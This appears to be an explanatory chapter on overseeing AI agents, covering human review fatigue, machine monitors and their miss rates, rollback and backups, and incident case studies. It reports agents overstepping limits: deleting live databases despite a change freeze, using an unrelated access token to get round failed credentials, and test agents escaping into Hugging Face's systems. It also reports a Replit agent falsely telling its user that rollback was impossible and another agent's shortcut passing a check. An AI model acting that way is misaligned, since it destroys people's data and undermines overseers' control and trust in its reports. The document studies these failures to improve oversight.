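In one test, an agent had to compare the speed of fruit flies filmed with a small light on and off. The laboratory's method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used only one fly. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. Using a different fly could have given a badly wrong answer. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps.

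Auditing afterwards can catch this kind of error, but it takes a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a team of five agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, so checking one answer would take about half an hour of reading. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but its explanation can be incomplete or wrong. An audit also comes too late for some actions, such as sending an ambulance.

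Live monitoring gives an overseer time to act, but only if they know what to look for. Another test asked agents to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher, Ryo, checked the labels by plotting the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He learned more from a glance at this plot than he would have from a scrolling log.

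However, the plot would not reveal labels that are shifted by one video frame. This happens when an agent passes data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one, without adjusting for the difference. The code runs without errors and the plot still shows the legs alternating, but each label describes the wrong moment.

The remaining option is steering, or setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. The laboratory debated how much guidance to give. A minimal prompt stated the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. Too little guidance leaves the agent to guess at the method, while too much means the scientist has already done the thinking. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more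 to run.

Programmers face similar trade-offs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them highly experienced, who use agents at work. The developers put effort into instructions and joint planning beforehand and into review afterwards, but rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps partly because they had split the work into small tasks that finished quickly. Reviewing was hard because they had not written the code, and after each fix by the agent they felt they had to check everything again. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and the interviews date from mid-2025, so the findings describe skilled early users rather than typical ones.

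### Bainbridge's ironies

The four conditions describe what an overseer needs on a given day. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation gradually takes away some of what overseers need. The paper is about industrial plants and aircraft, but its argument applies easily to AI agents.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of jobs, including taking over when something abnormal happens. The job is hardest at those moments, but skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a novice again by the time it fails.

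An operator who takes over suddenly also does not know what has been happening. Bainbridge notes that plant operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A dispatcher with sixty seconds to judge a move cannot do that.

Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

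As an AI agent becomes more reliable, its overseers get less practice at correcting it. If a dispatch agent makes 50 moves a day and 1% need correcting, dispatchers get practice about every other day. If only 0.01% need correcting, they get it about once in 200 days. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. The lack of practice is harder to notice while a new system's first overseers are still there, because they learned the job by doing it and their successors will not have done so.

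A person can oversee a machine that makes better decisions than they do when checking a decision is easier than making it. Bainbridge's claim that the monitor has "an impossible task" is too strong for these cases. Her argument is that an organisation installs a machine because it decides better than a person, and then asks the person to judge its decisions. A dispatcher could not forecast demand across the city as well as the agent does, but she could radio ambulance 7 and ask whether it had a patient. She can make that check without better judgement than the agent because she has a source of information that it lacks.

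### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead radiologists, even though radiologists can see the image for themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the very experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

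The radiologists had the skill to judge the image and were free to disagree with the system. They mainly lacked knowledge of how often it was wrong, which the experiment had deliberately hidden. So either the four conditions are not enough, or the knowledge condition is much more demanding than it sounds and includes an accurate idea of the system's current error rate.

People find that error rate hard to track. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports a randomised study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability fell in steps from 90% to 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the last round, when the AI was always wrong, they still classified more than half of the cases correctly. But only six of the 48 mentioned without being asked that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so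 when asked. The study tested one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly.

Overall accuracy can hide a decline in people's ability to catch an AI's mistakes. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by Stanford University and the UK's AI Security Institute in which 416 people made 35,613 judgements about an AI's answers. They were right 62.5% of the time alone, and 61.7% or 64.5% of the time with help, depending on which of two AI assistants they used. But when the AI was wrong, people caught 36.7% of the mistakes alone and only 20.6% with help. Better results when the AI was right made up for the loss. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the assistant made little difference, even though it had made people worse at catching mistakes, which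 is an overseer's main task.

There is less evidence on agents in particular. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. Participants often missed the hidden defects but felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, which could not have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. This matches the laboratory's experience with the flies, where nobody had a reason to look further because the result was plausible.

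### Whether skill wears away

The best-known field evidence for Bainbridge's other claim comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards.

This finding is a reason to measure unassisted performance elsewhere, but it does not yet prove skill loss. The earlier and later patients differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

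Randomised trials give firmer evidence about a shorter period. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports trials in which some participants had an AI assistant for a set of problems and then lost it without warning. In the first trial, on fractions, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. That gap probably overstates the effect, because the exclusion rules may have kept more weak participants in the AI group. A second trial, with 585 people, fixed this problem and found 71% for the AI group and 77% for those who had worked alone. A third, on reading comprehension, showed the same pattern.

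In the second trial, people who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found, using logic puzzles, that later performance depended more on how much people had kept reasoning independently than on how often they had asked for help.

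The sessions in these trials lasted about fifteen minutes, which is too short to wear away a skill that took years to learn. The trials show people practising less and, in some cases, giving up sooner, which matters most for beginners. *Brainrot* (2026) cites a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI help understood the code less well and were worse at debugging it, especially if they used the help passively. The evidence that new overseers will fail to acquire the skill is therefore stronger than the evidence that today's experts are losing it, which fits Bainbridge's worry about the second generation.

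### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". People stop reading requests when they approve one after another, and they lose the ability to judge work they no longer do themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop that Bainbridge could not have foreseen. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of their work. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next round of review worse. Mitchell and colleagues have not measured this loop in a deployed agent.

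Their slogan also goes beyond the evidence, because most of the studies they draw on involve people using AI to do a task, not people whose job is to supervise an agent. An inspector who reads other people's work all day may get better at inspecting. An overseer's skill probably grows or fades depending on how often they find a possible problem and learn whether they were right.

Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to assess, while an agent asks permission to act partway through a plan that the person must keep in mind. They partly agree with another objection, that better explanations will solve the problem, but point out that explanations help only those who read them critically. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education,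 likewise reports that explanations do not consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

Developers and deployers share responsibility for keeping human oversight effective. Developers could have an agent present a finished unit of work for review instead of asking about every step. Organisations that deploy agents could assign oversight to people who gain nothing from approving, rotate those staff, occasionally have them do the task unaided, and plant known errors to see whether they notice. Tracking how quickly overseers approve work could reveal fatigue, but it is also workplace surveillance, and managers might use the data for other purposes.

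In the heart-sound study that Neely describes, physicians who recorded their own view before they saw the AI's answer did no better overall, and in the last round they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the answer first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this popular remedy for overseers of agents. Rotation and planted errors look more promising because they don't rely on a tired person's judgement in the moment, but they still need testing with agents.

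### Where human review works

People do catch agents' mistakes. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a human reviewer stopped an agent's harmful change to a software project. The institute noted that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance.

Over-reliance is not inevitable in ordinary work either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical test could not reliably distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the physicians would have noticed a wrong assessment.

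Experienced users seem to give agents more freedom but interrupt them more often. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Users may have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. They may also have been giving the agent harder work that needed more correction.

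The quality of human oversight also depends on what people are asked to judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a particular command. Users probably rejected many of those plans as a matter of taste, not because they were dangerous. Still, the gap suggests that people engage far more with a question about what the agent should do than with yet another request to run a command.

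### Machine monitors

A machine may well be a better reviewer than a person by the fiftieth permission request in a session. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change.

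The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the machine let through, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of all dangerous commands. Having someone click through the same requests after the machine has checked them would therefore add almost nothing.

The comparison favours the machine in some respects. Anthropic sells the product, the testers were not working on their own projects, and nobody had told them to look out for danger. A model can also recognise a clearly dangerous command more easily than an action that merely goes beyond what the user wanted. In the earlier test, auto mode's checker missed 17% of real actions that overstepped in this way.

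A stricter monitor misses fewer dangerous actions but blocks more harmless ones. The quick first stage of Anthropic's two-stage checker, used alone, missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The slower second stage removes most of these false alarms, but it also lets more of the dangerous actions through. A hospital might prefer the stricter setting, but it would then need people to deal with the false alarms.

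A machine monitor has to meet some of the same conditions as a human overseer. The permission check in the dispatch room was not subject to fatigue, but it could not detect that number 7 had a patient.

People who review high-stakes changes behind such a monitor will face a worse version of Bainbridge's problem. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor stops 89% of those, the reviewer sees about one dangerous action in every 9,000, which is too rare for anyone to stay alert for by willpower. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift. In the dispatch room, dispatchers would allocate the idle ambulances themselves for an hour a day. The moves might be a little worse during that time, so the city would do best to choose a quiet hour.

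## Undoing what an agent has done

Some harmful actions will get past any mix of reviewers and monitors. How much harm they do then depends on whether anyone can undo them. A dispatcher can call number 4 back to the north within minutes, using some extra fuel, but that only helps if nobody there has collapsed in the meantime.

Reversibility is how fully people can undo the effects of an action, and how much money, effort and time that takes. Recovery is the work of getting a system, and the people who depend on it, back to an acceptable state. In the formula for lasting damage, recovery determines the last factor, the share of unblocked errors that staff fail to put right.

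### Rollback, compensation and repair

Rollback restores an earlier state, for example when an engineer loads last night's copy of a database table. Compensation leaves the original action in place and adds another to offset it, such as a refund. Repair deals with the mistake's effects on people, for example by treating an injury or helping someone whose booking disappeared. The table shows how each of these applies to four mistakes an agent could make.

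| Mistake | Rollback | Compensation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a table of bookings | Load a copy, if one exists | Re-enter bookings made since the copy | Help customers who arrived and found no booking |
| Pays the wrong supplier $10,000 | Rarely possible once the money has arrived | Ask the supplier to send it back | Cover the right supplier's losses from late payment |
| Publishes a password and a patient's diagnosis | Take the page down, though others may have copied it | Change the password (nothing offsets the diagnosis) | Warn and support the patient |
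| Sends the nearest ambulance away | Impossible once someone has needed it | Send another one | Treat the patient and tell the family what happened |

The deleted table is the easiest of these to undo, because a copy of the data is as good as the original. But a rollback also removes correct work. If the agent deletes the table at 3 pm and the only copy dates from 2 am, loading it loses 13 hours of bookings.

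Recovering a mistaken payment requires the recipient's cooperation. If nine in ten recipients return a mistaken $10,000, each mistake still costs $1,000 on average, plus the time staff spend asking for the money back. If an agent publishes a password, the owner can change it so that the published one is useless to a thief, but there is no equivalent remedy for a published diagnosis, because it stays true.

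### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. After nine days, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and given it eleven warnings in capital letters. Lemkin hadn't realised that Replit used the same database for testing and for live data. This meant that an agent working on the app could reach all the data.

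The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and the agent had no good basis for the claim because it lacked access to Replit's documentation on backups. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). The app was a demonstration containing real data, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, so the case was less grave than the term "production database" suggests. Replit's chief executive announced that apps would get separate databases for testing and live use.

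*How I Dropped Our Production Database* is Alexey Grigorev's account of an incident at DataTalks.Club, the online course platform he runs. On 26 February 2026 he was moving another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with the agent Claude Code. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a "state file". Claude Code advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he put them together to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

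Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore found no record of any infrastructure and began building it all again. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old Terraform folder. He did not notice the agent unpack it and replace the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. The agent then proposed finishing the cleanup with "terraform destroy". That seemed logical to him, so he let the agent run it. The command removes everything that a Terraform configuration manages, according to HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command*.

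At about 11 pm the platform went down. Its database, which held two and a half years of students' homework, was gone, and so were the automatic snapshots. Around midnight Grigorev paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. AWS staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his account, and 24 hours after the deletion they restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

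PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses, lost its database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when its login details failed to match. It searched for another way in and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The agent used the token to delete the disk that held the live database, which took nine seconds and one request to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

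The backups on that disk disappeared too, which left Crane with a copy three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the records from card payments, calendars and emails. Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover the data.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway reports that the customer has all its data back. He disagrees with Crane about the backups and says they only looked unavailable after the deletion. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. Abdelwahab does not say outright which copy Railway used to restore the data.

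Instructions did not stop the agent in any of these cases. Lemkin had declared a freeze, Grigorev had asked for only the duplicates to be deleted, and Crane's agent had a rule against running destructive commands unless asked. Grigorev also could have refused the command but didn't, so his case is partly a failure of human approval. In each case, the data was recovered from a layer that the agent could not reach.

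Grigorev and Crane were also lucky, because each recovered his data from a copy he had not arranged. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong disk with the same kind of request, apparently without an agent. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The thread does not show whether Railway later found a copy. An organisation that depends on its provider's private backups cannot know in advance whether the provider will restore its data.

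### The same mistakes on different databases

Those deletions happened in deployment tools and cloud services. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, examined what happens at a lower level, when the mistake reaches the database engine, the program that stores and retrieves the data.

In the first test, which involved no AI, a script made the same 22 mistakes, where they applied, on four widely used database engines. The mistakes included dropping tables, deleting every row, and running a cleanup meant for test data on live data. Without backups, protected records were permanently lost in 17 of 21 cases on PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 on each of MySQL and MariaDB, and 15 of 17 on SQLite. With the minimum backup that each engine's documentation describes, nothing was permanently lost.

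This confirms that the documented recipes work, but the conditions were ideal. The team made each backup just before the mistake, and no customer placed an order in between. Restoring the data did not always restore the whole system. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created remained after the restore.

The team then gave six small language models the job of maintaining an imaginary shop's data, in 9,468 trials on nine engines. Some tasks carried unstated risks, such as freeing space on a disk that was 95% full. There were no backups this time, so the only protection was any undo feature built into the engine. The main comparison used four of the models, with each engine on its default settings.

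| Engine | Trials with a loss at first | Still lost after built-in undo | Original records lost, not just a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ClickHouse | 15.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 13.7% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 15.3% | 7.2% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 13.2% | 11.1% |

The agents initially did about as much damage on Cassandra as on MySQL but, unlike MySQL, Cassandra takes a snapshot before emptying or dropping a table. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes but has no such protection for deleted rows. The researchers tried to recover the data within seconds. If nobody had noticed the loss for ten minutes, a table dropped from ClickHouse would have been gone for good.

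Lasting loss ranged from 0% to about 15% of trials across the nine engines and from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four models, so the choice of engine mattered about as much as the choice of model.

In more than half of the trials with lasting loss (215 of 392), the shop lost only a backup copy of its orders. In most of these, the agent was following an instruction to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list left out the copy. A person could also easily delete a backup that is stored beside the live data under a name that looks like clutter.

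Tighter permissions did not always help. In the full-disk task, PostgreSQL and MySQL sometimes blocked an agent from dropping or emptying a table. In 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL, the agent then deleted rows from that table, which its permissions still allowed.

People also need to know what to restore. At least 20% of the trials in which the agent caused damage ended without a usable account of it, mostly because the agent ran out of turns before it could report. Kaya and colleagues advise operators to compare the database before and after the run rather than rely on the agent's report. Lemkin did have a report, but because of it he nearly decided against a rollback that worked.

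The percentages are not a reliable guide to other settings. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, and stronger ones might make fewer mistakes, or different ones. Only three of the seven hypotheses that the team registered in advance passed their tests, two of them largely because of how the comparison was set up. The zero for Cassandra comes from a recovery test that the team added after seeing its first results. On MySQL, the test software had cleared a log that might have helped recover some of the data. The researchers disclose that they make a database tool, LibreDB Studio, and sell a related product.

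The explanation for the differences is better supported than their size. Cassandra's snapshots are a documented default, and they work the same way whether a small model, a large model or an engineer drops the table.

### Building undo into the action

Databases have long let users undo work in progress. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, and users can cancel it at any point before committing it. But databases differ in which commands they can undo this way. When a script by Kaya and colleagues dropped a table inside a transaction and then cancelled the transaction, PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table. MySQL and MariaDB did not, because they commit automatically before dropping a table. An engineer who relied on this safeguard in MySQL, as they could in PostgreSQL, would lose the table.

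An agent's work often runs across several companies' systems, and no airline will hold a seat while the agent negotiates with a hotel. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem's *Sagas* (1987) proposes splitting a long job into steps, each paired with another that compensates for it. If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order. For example, if an agent has booked a flight and then a hotel but can't find a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

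Compensations cost money and can fail, so it is better to leave the steps that are hardest to undo until last. The models did the reverse when they cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. By the time they raised the problem, someone else could have taken the seat.

Shishir Patil, Tianjun Zhang and colleagues applied similar ideas to language models in *GoEX* (2024). They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to judge the action beforehand. Their system therefore lets the model act and then asks the person to judge the result, as long as the system can undo the action or at least confine the damage. This could spare reviewers some of the requests they approve without reading. It would not have helped PocketOS, because Crane had no way to undo the action.

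*STRATUS* (Yinfang Chen, Jiaqi Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses undo in agents that repair cloud services. If an attempted repair leaves the service in a worse state, the system reverses the whole repair, as a database does with a failed transaction, and tries something else. On two sets of test failures, its success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. Undoing failed repairs partly answers Hochstein's worry that an agent will pile one on another. The method works only for repairs that can be undone. For example, restoring a service's settings does not recall incorrect invoices already sent to customers.

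A simpler method is to delay deletions. Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its website, but requests sent directly by software took effect at once. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the delay to those requests too. Abdelwahab's advice is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The delay requires two more days of storage and is somewhat inconvenient for anyone who needs data gone immediately.

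None of these methods helps if the agent can also delete what is needed to undo its actions, as it did at DataTalks.Club. If the snapshots had been in a separate account that the agent could not log in to, Grigorev could have restored from them himself that night.

### When nothing can be put right

Some people never get back their data or their place in a queue. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 types of failure. In 42 of the incidents, the people affected could not undo the action, correct the result or get a meaningful remedy.

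In 22 of these, a person had been involved at each step, and the error was usually in something the system had written. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. The false claims were removed but returned three days later.

In the other 20, the agent had been working more independently, and the problem was usually something it had done. Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed someone from a waiting list who had never dealt with the agent or its user. When the user asked it to reverse this, it reported that it could not restore the person's place. Adding the name again at the bottom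 would only have compensated for the removal, and poorly if the class had just one free spot.

Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody can add a way to undo an action after an agent has taken it, because undoing it depends on what the action left intact. The cases generally support this, although occasionally a provider's hidden copy has made recovery possible.

The 42 cases are 6% of the total, but that is not an estimate of how often repair fails, because news reports favour dramatic losses and organisations rarely publicise their mistakes, whether or not they fixed them. The two databases do not record whether an outcome could be undone, so the researchers inferred this from the reports.

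### How much to lose, and for how long

Someone who knows only that an organisation has backups cannot tell how quickly it could use them or how much they would leave out. Engineers set a target for each. The recovery time objective is the longest the organisation can manage without the system. The recovery point objective is the largest amount of recent work it can accept losing, expressed as a length of time.

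A company that makes one backup a day can lose up to 24 hours of work. Replit's *September 4, 2026* release notes describe such a schedule, with one full restore point a day for a live database. That may be enough for a course platform, where students can hand in a day's homework again, but it would not be enough for a bank's payments. The usual solution for payments is to keep a continuous log of changes as well, so that engineers can restore the database to its state just before the mistake.

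The dispatch room needs radios, a paper map and people who have practised using them. It takes 20 calls an hour, so it cannot wait for a restore, and ambulance positions from an hour ago would be useless for dispatching.

DataTalks.Club's recovery setup was not designed to meet either kind of target. Its nightly snapshot ran at 2 am, so by 11 pm the latest one was about 21 hours old. Restoring the platform took another 24 hours.

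How long an organisation keeps each copy also matters. Under the schedule in Railway's *Backups*, daily copies last six days, weekly copies 27 and monthly copies 89. If an agent corrupts some prices and nobody notices for ten days, every daily copy will contain the wrong prices. The newest clean copy will be a weekly one, which could be up to seven days older than the mistake. Loading it would wipe out as much as 17 days of work, so engineers would probably restore only the damaged prices from it, which they can do only if they know which prices the agent changed.

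### Why an untested backup is weak evidence

"A backup you have never restored is unverified," according to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*. A message that last night's backup succeeded shows only that the backup program ran. The file could still be empty, lack a table or need a password that nobody kept.

More nights of success messages from a backup program add little evidence that the backups can be restored. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone set up the backups wrongly, so that none of them can be restored. After 300 nights of success messages the chance is still 10%, because the program would send the same messages whether or not the setup was wrong. Successfully restoring one backup would rule out this error.

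Backups can fail without anyone noticing, as the code-hosting company GitLab found in an incident that involved no AI. In January 2017 an engineer deleted the live database by mistake while working on the wrong server. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains that the regular backups had been failing because of mismatched software versions, and that the warning emails had not arrived. GitLab restored the database from a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours before the deletion, and lost the work its users had done in between.

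The remedy is a recovery drill, in which staff or software restore a backup and check that it works. Grigorev now runs one every night at about 3 am. A program builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and another counts the rows in one table to confirm that the database can be read. The copy then stays switched off until the next night's copy replaces it, so he always has a recent one he could start quickly.

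His check would pass a copy with half the courses missing, as long as that one table were readable. It would be better to compare the size of every important table with its size the night before. This kind of drill also doesn't show whether an agent could delete the backups. To test that, someone would have to log in with the agent's permissions and try, preferably on a spare copy.

Restoring data can cause further damage. One Railway customer reported in *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* (2026) that during a recovery attempt, Railway's own agent attached an empty disk in place of the one that held the data. This is a single user's account, and the outcome is unclear from the thread. It is still a good reason to restore into a new database and check it before switching over, as Grigorev's drill does. People under pressure are likely to skip the check unless they have practised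 it.

### Does easy undo make people careless?

The IRGC warns, in relation to resilience, that confidence in recovery can encourage people to take more risks. The same warning applies to undo, and Grigorev's account is the strongest evidence for it here. He admits that he relied too much on the agent to run Terraform, and on backups that he assumed existed and had never fully tested. A single account cannot show how common this is, and the same confidence might well have led him to approve the command if he had been working with a human assistant.

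It often makes sense to delegate more when mistakes are cheap to reverse. In the bank example from the deferral rule, a mistake costs $10,000, a review costs $20 and the reviewer is always right, so the agent should act alone only if it is at least 99.8% sure. If the bank could reverse any wrong payment for $200, the threshold would fall to 90% (1 − 20/200).

A bank that overestimates how dependable its undo is will let the agent act on payments that should be reviewed. Suppose the undo works nine times in ten, and the other time the bank loses the full $10,000. A mistake then costs $1,180 on average (0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000), and the threshold for acting without review should be 98.3%. A bank that believes its undo always works will let the agent act when it is 95% sure. The bank expects this to cost $10 per payment on average, half the price of a review, but it actually costs $59.

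So the objection is about confidence that nobody has tested. Drills test it, but slowly. If 30 restores in a row succeed, and the tests are independent, the bank can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in ten would fail. Nightly drills reach 30 in a month, and a year of them without a failure brings the figure below 1%. Quarterly drills would take more than seven years to reach 30.

Drills do not address a harder version of the objection, that the person who benefits from the convenience of an agent may not be the one who bears the burden when its actions have to be undone. PocketOS got all its data back, but the rental firms had already spent their Saturday at the counter with customers they couldn't identify. If Crane had counted only permanent data loss, the incident would have seemed harmless.

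An organisation can correct for this by counting every restore as a failure, even when no data is lost, and by adding up the hours that customers and staff spent waiting. A team whose agent makes a restore necessary twice a month then has to explain why, and the organisation can reduce the agent's permissions before a restore fails. Grigorev restricted his agents' permissions after a single incident. They can still propose changes to the infrastructure, but he reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

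## Noticing a failure and having the authority to stop

Grigorev could restrict his agents straight away because he had seen the failure himself, understood it and was in charge of the platform. In a larger organisation, different people usually fill these roles. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, recognise what it means, and tell someone with the authority to stop the work. That person has to stop it, and later someone has to decide whether it can restart.

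Any of these steps can fail. Suppose a dispatcher hears over the radio that ambulance 7 has a patient while her screen shows it as idle. She may be too busy to notice the mismatch, or she may blame a slow screen. If she realises that the agent is relying on the same wrong status, she may tell a colleague at the end of the shift instead of the supervisor. The supervisor may hesitate to suspend a system that management has just paid for. If the supervisor does suspend it, someone may switch it back on as soon as the link recovers, although the permission check would still miss the next stall.

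The chance that a warning stops the work is the product of four chances:

chance of a halt = noticing × recognising × telling the right person × halting

Each step's chance of success applies only to cases in which the earlier steps worked. If each of the four steps works 90% of the time, 66% of warnings lead to a halt. If warnings reach the right person only half the time, this falls to 36%. A stop button that always worked would then raise it to just over 40%, while restoring reporting to 90% would bring it back to 66%.

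### Six weeks of warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents under test went beyond their intended limits and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that its staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier.

| Date | What people saw | What they did |
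|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet, neither of which was allowed | The leaders of the later response did not learn of the messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a security test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found signs of tampering in a shared software service | They opened a security incident and repaired the service |
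| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Tests resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert | Responders began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence from the two companies matched | OpenAI told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its part publicly |

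The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained it, and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about its agents' part until a week after the event.

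These agents were fairly easy to notice. Nobody had told them to be stealthy, and their activity was loud and repetitive, according to SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, a summary of a panel of security specialists. They had even caused an outage at OpenAI. The response failed mostly at the steps after detection.

### Who knew what

The people who led the response on 5 July did not know that agents had been exchanging messages, or why that mattered. Another team at OpenAI had seen some of the messages in late May, and the responders on 27 June had worked out that agents were using the shared service to communicate. OpenAI has not said whom the team told in May, or why the on-call staff let the test continue.

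Because the responders were missing this information, the incident looked to them like a security flaw in one piece of software, and the obvious remedy was to fix it. They did not know that a group of agents was sharing what it learned and continuing to look for ways out, a problem that repairing a single service could not solve. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

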